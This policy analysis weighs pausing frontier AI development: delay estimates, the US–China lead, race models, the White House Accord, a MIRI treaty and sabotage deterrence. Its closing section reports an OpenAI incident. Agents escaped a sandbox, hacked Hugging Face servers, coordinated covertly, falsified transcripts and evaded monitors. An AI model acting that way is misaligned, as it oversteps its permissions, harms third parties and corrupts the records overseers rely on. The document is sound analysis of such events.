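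*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimated delays to these two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
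|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows because each new model has its own wait, but it grows slowly because the substitute model is only slightly behind. The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are generous because they assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that the September essay called for.

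Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland reports a median delay of two or three days to dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a stronger measure, a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, would delay the period of very rapid self-improvement by about a year if it started in January 2027.

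The number of days in these estimates is very uncertain. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one forecasters now infer below 4 percent. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), a variant of the model, changing a single assumption so that AI is slow to learn which experimental results will be valuable in practice delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

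A waiting period can also be valuable even if it hardly delays superintelligence. Two weeks of testing, for example, could reveal that a new model is misaligned before it has influenced its successor.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most public measurements of the lead compare closed American models with *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open model's score on a combined index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. The figure grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so it can overstate how far behind the Chinese developer is.

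Other measurements give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. For cyberattack skills, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, place the Chinese model GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete cyber exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. The gap in this field may be narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months for more recent models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

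The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

None of these scores includes unreleased systems, so a secret state project would not appear in them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could shift the true gap in either direction. If American companies hold their models for 120 days before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for 30, Kimi's 64-day gap becomes 154 days. If the holding times are reversed, China is 26 days ahead.

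A gap measured from past releases also differs from the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If closed models stopped improving, open models would catch up in about 3.1 months at their current rate. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is based on the opposite expectation, that Chinese progress would slow without American models to copy. How long the United States could safely stop depends largely on which expectation is right.

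### A 60-day stop against the measured lead

Suppose the US government orders all leading US developers to halt for 60 days while investigators examine a fault in one of their systems. The table compares this with a permanent rule that every new model must wait 60 days before it can assist research. Gould and Bostock estimate that such a rule would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The comparison assumes that China continues at its ordinary pace, that its current lag in days stays the same, and that released models reflect each side's true position.

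| Measured lead | Days | Left after one 60-day halt | Left at superintelligence under a 60-day waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 | 4 | −62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 | 33 | −33 |
| Epoch AI, general capability | about 120 | 60 | about −6 |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability | about 195 | 135 | 69 |

The United States would still be ahead after the halt on every measure, but only barely on the first. In the earlier cost example, two months without the system is a loss of 4 units, so the fixed-cost threshold is 8 percent and a single alarm would justify the halt. The waiting rule looks much milder but uses up more of the lead, because it applies to one model after another. Under this rule, China would reach superintelligence first on three of the four measures. That might not happen in practice, since slower American progress would also leave China with less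 to distil, and the government could lift the rule if China came close.

### The objection that safety needs years

The AI Futures Project doubts that any of these leads is long enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety work. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei's essay supports three bills on chip controls for this purpose. Mowshowitz agrees but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

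The objection is weaker against a stop to investigate one suspect system. Engineers might trace a fault to a recent change in training and undo that change within weeks, without knowing how to align a superintelligence. But if they find that the fault comes from methods every developer uses, the lead may run out before they can fix it. They would then have to choose between restarting a system they now have more reason to distrust and letting the rival pass them.

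Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If that fails and China seems determined to race, the fallback is to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would likewise let the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In the proposal's illustrative example, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and safety rules could reduce this to around 40 percent while keeping the country ahead. Using a lead for caution could therefore be well worthwhile even if the lead is too short to make AI safe.

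To follow this fallback, a government would need to know how close its rival was. Published estimates of the lead range from about two to ten months, and hidden systems could put the true figure outside that range. A cautious government would have to keep some of its lead in reserve, which would leave less time for safety work. It would also be under constant pressure to treat signs of Chinese progress as a reason to accelerate.

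Timing is a further difficulty. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that safety work achieves less during a pause that comes too early, and that such a pause may add no time to the critical period or even shorten it. It recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. But waiting for a model to look dangerous is also risky. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A developer cannot choose when it will be warned about a suspect system, and if it has already spent its lead on general caution, it may have none left by then.

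## The view that stopping is affordable only when both sides stop

A developer with no lead left can still stop without falling behind if its rival stops at the same time. People who hold this view accept much of the case against stopping alone, and look for an arrangement in which both sides stop and each can check that the other has. Amodei's call for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments is a cautious step in that direction.

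A joint stop changes both terms of the evidence threshold. The cost of stopping, C, falls because neither side gains ground, so the remaining costs are lost revenue, lost services and the expense of checking. The averted share, a, rises because the rival's system stops too. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a close rivalry, a joint stop lowers C from 40 to 10 and raises a from 0.5 to 0.9, with developers outside the arrangement accounting for the remaining tenth. The fixed-cost threshold then falls from 80 to 11 percent, and the false-alarm threshold from 44 to 10 percent. The two thresholds are now so close that people who disagree about whether a misaligned system is an asset to its owner could still agree to a joint stop.

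Warnings also become useful again if both sides stop together. After an alarm, the earlier team's suspicion is 29 percent, which is too low to justify stopping alone but high enough to justify a joint stop. The test is therefore worth about 0.9 instead of nothing.

These figures assume that the rival complies. If it secretly continues, the team is back to C = 40 and a = 0.5. Averaging over the two possibilities shows how confident a team at 29 percent should be that the rival will comply before it joins the stop: at least 61 percent under the fixed-cost rule, or 42 percent under the false-alarm rule. *Verification*, the means by which each side checks the other's compliance, has to provide that confidence, but by this reckoning it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

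### Three companies in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster competing AI companies move than they would under a common rule. In the model, three equal companies pass through a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, while 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest to customers.

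In the model, danger comes both from running a powerful system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers as it accumulates. A year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower company therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer there.

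A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out what they all have at stake. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start raises a company's odds against a given rival by about 8 percent. A company one year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the companies need a reduction of only r, their monthly discount rate, because they all arrive together and delay does not change anyone's chance of the prize. A company in a race needs

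Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is N times larger than under the common rule because each company counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. The second term is the lure of the prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

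| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company at 0.06%, the other two free to choose | 35% for the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |

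The common rule in the table maximises the companies' own combined payoff, so they would choose it out of self-interest. Each company would then gain by breaking it.

The prize and the shared hazard both contribute to the gap between 75 and 6 percent, and the share Gan attributes to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it after making each company count its full hazard closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If racing carries only a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 percent, and the shared hazard matters slightly more than the prize.

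In the last row of the table, where only one company nearly halts, the risk falls by 18 points out of 75, an averted share of about 0.24. Under the common rule, the share is about 0.92. If stopping alone also has a fixed cost of 40 on the scale of L = 100, a share of 0.24 puts the fixed-cost threshold above 100 percent, so no warning could justify stopping alone.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research created, so they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

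### How far to trust the 69 months

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that the companies would race at exactly that pace. The 69 months is a result, but it depends heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates steadily with time. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and they would go at full speed even under a common rule.

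The length of the takeoff matters too. If it lasts a year or less at the pace that originally took 18 months, and κ stays the same, the racing companies put the maximum 95 percent of their computing power into capability research. The model assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. It leaves out revenue from customers and counts a catastrophe only as a loss to the companies.

The most serious omission here is foreign competition. Sixty-nine months is almost six years, far longer than the published estimates of the American lead over China, so a common rule for American companies could not last nearly that long unless China accepted a similar one.

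### What the White House Accord asks of companies

American companies do now have a common commitment, though it concerns safety checks and leaves their speed alone. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

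1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

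The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A signatory that finds signs of misalignment is supposed to repair the fault, but it can keep the system running while it does so. The auditor judges whether the controls work but cannot order a stop. As Gan points out, companies need not publish what their auditors find, so a competitor whose system has the same fault may never hear about it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and could share warnings at those meetings, although Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

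Gan's model also suggests that better safety work would reduce risk much less without a speed limit. If all three companies raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same share under a common speed limit, the risk would be about 4 percent. The model cannot show how well the accord's auditors and board committees will work, and an auditor who catches a dangerous model before release could reduce risk more than the average figures suggest.

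### A treaty that halts new training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, and it wants a far stricter rule between states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely. This might take decades, during which people could keep using existing AI.

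The main limit applies to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the limit, so the coalition would also restrict some AI research.

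Checking compliance begins with the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of these inspections.

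The research ban would be harder to verify, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues point to earlier restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields also need materials that inspectors can look for. A researcher working on a better training method may need no special equipment until it is time to test it.

One proposal for a halt estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pact binding only the United States and China might extend that to a couple of years. How much of the strategic disadvantage such a pact prevents therefore depends on how long the halt lasts. The two countries could investigate one suspect system together without worrying much about third parties, but a halt lasting decades would need almost every country with advanced chips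 to join. The proposal would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions as a fallback.

This treaty prohibits large training runs whatever a developer has found, so neither side has to report a warning sign before the other stops, and nobody has to prove that a particular system is misaligned. But the treaty would do less about existing systems, because a limit on new training would not switch off an approved model that began to show signs of misaligned aims. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so they could raise the matter there, but they would still have to agree on what the evidence meant.

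Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They also say that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American technological lead, and that inspectors might learn secrets.

### Building an off switch first

Governments that are not ready to halt could first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and order the halt later. Barnett and Scher (2025), also at MIRI, call these means an *off switch* in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The work mentioned earlier on technical requirements for a halt covers the technical side, such as tracking chips and shutting down systems in data centres.

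An off switch suits a suspect system better than a permanent ban, because both countries could keep developing AI until someone had a reason to stop. They would also prepare before any emergency. Inspectors would already know where the chips were, so a rival could confirm a shutdown in days instead of negotiating access for months while the suspect system ran.

The hard part is deciding who may use the switch. If both sides must agree, the side less convinced of the danger can block a halt. A team that has seen an alarm might put the chance of misalignment at 29 percent and want to stop, while its rival trusts its own tests, puts the chance at 2 percent, and refuses. If either side can act alone, the one that is behind may be tempted to call a halt whenever the leader is close to a valuable breakthrough. One compromise would let either side trigger a halt of a few weeks but require both to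 agree to extend it. False alarms would then do fairly little harm, and the two governments would have time to examine the evidence together.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have agreed to something much more modest. Economic officials meeting in New York ahead of Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026 discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the wider economic and trade consultations as candid and constructive.

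*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the two commitments the visit produced. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but called the technology AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

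The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

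The September wording on AI does not limit development, require any reporting, or define an incident. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers would presumably qualify. A warning sign inside a company, such as a model that behaves differently when it does not detect a test, may not, although a joint stop would do the most good at that stage. The channel still has some value, because officials who already know whom to call can pass on a warning in hours, and a government that has reported minor incidents honestly will find it easier to get others to listen when it reports a serious one.

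### China's objection

In Qi's article in *Global Times*, Chinese experts object that a slowdown would protect American dominance. The article presents the American dispute over whether to slow down or refuse a moratorium as no real conflict. It may reflect Beijing's public position more than what its officials believe, but American proposals give the objection some support. Amodei pairs pacing with tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the AI Futures Project's fallback is to go as slowly as possible without losing to China. From Beijing, such plans look like an offer to slow down only as far as the United States can while staying ahead.

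The design of a joint stop could answer part of the objection. If both countries pause for a year, each resumes where it left off and the American lead is intact. The United States could also use its much greater computing power during the year to prepare more experiments for the restart. Under a common ceiling such as MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, however, both countries can train models up to the same size, and the extra American chips are of little use for training. For this reason, Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the treaty, while China might count it as a benefit.

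The United States may therefore reject a ceiling that China considers fair, while China may suspect a trick in a pause that the United States would accept. One way to resolve this disagreement is Tan's prize-sharing, which would guarantee the slower side part of the gains from AI. The two governments could also begin with a stop too short to affect the balance between them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

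Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals can restrain each other without a treaty, because each expects the other to sabotage an all-out bid for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state might begin with spies and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training run, and in the extreme case it would bomb the rival's data centres.

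MAIM raises the expected loss from continuing. Suppose the owner of a suspect system sees a one-in-four chance that its rival will attack if it keeps the system running, and expects an attack to cause a loss of 80 on the earlier scale. Continuing then carries an extra expected loss of 20. The fixed-cost threshold falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the false-alarm threshold from 44 to 22 percent. If the expected loss from an attack reached 40, the owner should stop even without any evidence of misalignment. These results hold only if the owner believes that stopping would remove the danger of attack.

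Oscar Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) breaks the deterrence argument into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China would have to be willing to take drastic action to prevent this, and the United States would have to back down instead of escalating. Each premise is uncertain, and deterrence fails if any of them is false.

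In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object to comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, countries threaten to retaliate if attacked, so a country can avoid war by not attacking. Under MAIM, they threaten to attack first, in response to research. A nuclear launch is also hard to mistake for anything else, while nobody can say exactly when an AI project has gone too far. A government might strike too early because of a false report, or wait until sabotage no longer worked.

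Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge. Large AI projects are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service, and a state may hold back if it merely thinks an attack is likely. They also argue that the alternatives, such as an open race, are worse.

The reply is more convincing about detection than about stability. Spies can probably find a huge data centre, but they will find it harder to learn whether the system inside is suspect or whether its owner has stopped using it for research. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to disperse its chips, guard its buildings and conceal its progress, which would make a halt harder to verify. It may even rush to finish before it is attacked. MAIM therefore works best alongside inspections, which give a state some way to prove it has stopped.

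### Whether to tell the rival

A developer or government that finds a warning sign might want its rival to know, because the rival's system may have the same fault. The LessWrong post discussed earlier gives a way to estimate the effect of that knowledge. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a rival that puts the chance of misalignment at 5 percent will continue even if it is certain that the other side will stop.

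Now the developer discloses an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 20. If the rival fully believes that the fault is shared, its estimate rises to 51 percent, and it should stop if it is at least 11 percent confident that the developer will too. If the rival is suspicious and treats the alarm as having a ratio of only 3, its estimate rises to 14 percent, and it needs to be at least 70 percent confident. Even a warning that the rival largely discounts can therefore make a joint stop possible, if verification provides the confidence the rival still needs.

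The rival has good reason to be suspicious, since a developer might invent a fault to slow the rival down. The developer could share the test instead of just the result, so that the rival could try it on its own system. This would avoid handing over the suspect model, but a detailed description of a fault may reveal how the system works or how to attack it.

In Gan's model, rivals sometimes respond to restraint by slowing down rather than rushing ahead. When one company slows down slightly, its competitors do too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each company keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of companies. For three companies, the prize must be more than three times that value. For two, the condition always holds, because a company that is already pulling ahead has less to gain from going faster still. However, competitors only partly match the restraint,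 and the model covers commercial rivals. A government that sees a chance to overtake a military adversary may behave differently.

The danger of attack depends on what the disclosure reveals. Telling a rival that a powerful system may be slipping out of control gives it a reason to strike before the system spreads, particularly if the owner means to keep it running. The rival has much less reason to strike if the owner has already shut the system down and lets inspectors confirm it. Stopping first also makes the warning more believable, because a state would rarely give up its best system to support a lie. But the state has then stopped alone, at least until the rival responds, and how long it can safely wait depends on its lead.

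## What AI companies did when warning signs appeared in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped a suspect system and disclosed what the system had done, without any promise that its competitors would stop too. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published an account with dates and let outside researchers examine part of the evidence, so the case provides the fullest public record so far of how a leading developer responds to warning signs during a race.

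According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that had escaped their isolated test environment ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 10 and July 13. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that was trained to be unusually persistent and never intended for release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

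Ordinary error is a poor explanation for this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Some other agents declined to take part. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers they needed but had inferred from public documents that a strict grader would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's grader did not check for this.

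### Eight weeks of signals

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The finding did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
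| July 5 | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level takeover of an internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
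| July 23–25 | The investigation continued | Locked away the prototype's weights, then stopped all training and use of it and of models derived from it |

OpenAI took much longer to recognise the problem than to act on it. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert on July 19, and locking away the weights took another four days.

The brief stop in early July failed. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found in the internal service and restarted the evaluations, but agents were back on the internet the next day by another route. The repair did not address the models' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions, which nobody in charge of the repair had yet seen as the main problem.

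### What outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board.

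OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to agents' attempts to look up solutions, while METR concludes that they attacked chiefly to learn how the test would be scored. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI replies that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. A developer that relies on transcripts to assess later warnings needs to know that the suspect system cannot edit them.

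METR's investigation concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response to them. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, while drafting the report, it worried that publication might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of what the agents under investigation did, but the only explanation of why OpenAI did not act sooner comes from OpenAI itself.

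### How long the pauses lasted

Right after the incident, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks but does not give its dates. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety concerns.

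OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted 39 days if it began when the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI paused any work on it that did not meet new security requirements. By September 1, the company had confirmed the rating, judged its safeguards sufficient and promised a release "soon". Outside researchers were reporting results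 from GPT-6 Astra by October (Chandra and colleagues, *TheoPhysEval*, 2026).

The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* dates that incident to September 2, while other accounts give September 20.

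Training resumed on October 1, this time with no internet access for frontier training runs. The second pause lasted 11 days if it began on September 20, or about six days if it began with the announcement. Whichever date is correct for the event, it happened less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stronger controls.

### What the pauses cost

The most precise figure OpenAI has published is for the automated systems that now monitor what its models do and what they write in their reasoning. This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not to all of OpenAI's computing. If the supply of chips for this work is fixed, the company can do about a sixth less of it. After 12 weeks, the monitoring would have displaced as much work as a two-week halt, and it continues after training resumes. A developer that considers only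 the length of a pause may therefore underestimate how much work it will lose, because the new safeguards can displace more work than the pause itself.

Experts told Forlini that the computing power for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety and alignment research, said in August that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast.

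Investor pressure is harder to connect to these decisions. The September fall in AI stocks followed calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *TIME* in August that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to Forkast. Altman was preparing the company for a share sale at the time, so his remark is weak evidence of what investors were asking for in private.

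OpenAI has not estimated how much of its lead it lost, which is the most important loss for this subject. Its competitors were free to keep training and releasing models during its pauses. Chinese open-weight models had still not caught up by December, according to Raschka's measurements, but these group all closed models together, so they cannot show whether OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic or Google. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay had a very small effect, which suggests that OpenAI also lost little from its shorter pauses.

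### Why the early signs led nowhere

OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated the early signs, and concedes that some should have prompted action sooner. The sequence of events supports this. One team saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff identified an improvised board again on June 27. On July 5, the leaders responsible for handling that day's incident did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

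If each of the three signs was six times as likely with misaligned models as with sound ones, and the team began with a 2 percent suspicion of misalignment, any one sign would raise that to only 11 percent. Two would raise it to 42 percent and all three to 82 percent, enough to justify a stop even under the stricter threshold in the earlier example of a close rivalry. The actual combined probability would be lower because the signs arose from similar behaviour in the same internal service and so were not fully independent, but nobody was in a position to combine the evidence.

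Strategic calculation is a less likely explanation for the June decision than error by the on-call staff, who seem to have misjudged what they were looking at. Stopping one evaluation of one unreleased prototype would hardly have set OpenAI back, so even a company determined to stay ahead had little reason to let it continue. The alert on June 27 should have been enough reason to stop it.

Competition could still have influenced which activities OpenAI watched. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it ran them mainly on the work it considered riskiest and not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". Monitoring takes computing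 power that a company in a race wants for research, so a developer can miss warnings without anyone deciding to ignore them.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI has published the June 27 advice without the reasons for it, and METR did not examine the matter. Evidence that staff proposed wider monitoring and managers refused because of the expense or delay would considerably change this assessment.

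### Whether rivalry held OpenAI back

| Stop | Evidence at the time | Known harm outside OpenAI | What OpenAI gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations, early July | Takeover of an internal service | None | About two days of testing |
| Research prototype, late July | Confirmed break-in | Yes | A model it never planned to sell |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | The break-in and its own rapid progress | Yes | Two weeks of training, and longer for the largest run |
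| Some work on Astra, from August 7 | Astra's skill at cyberattacks | None from Astra | Several weeks' delay to parts of the work |
| Training of its most capable models, September | A research model's limited internet access | None reported from that event | Training until October 1 |

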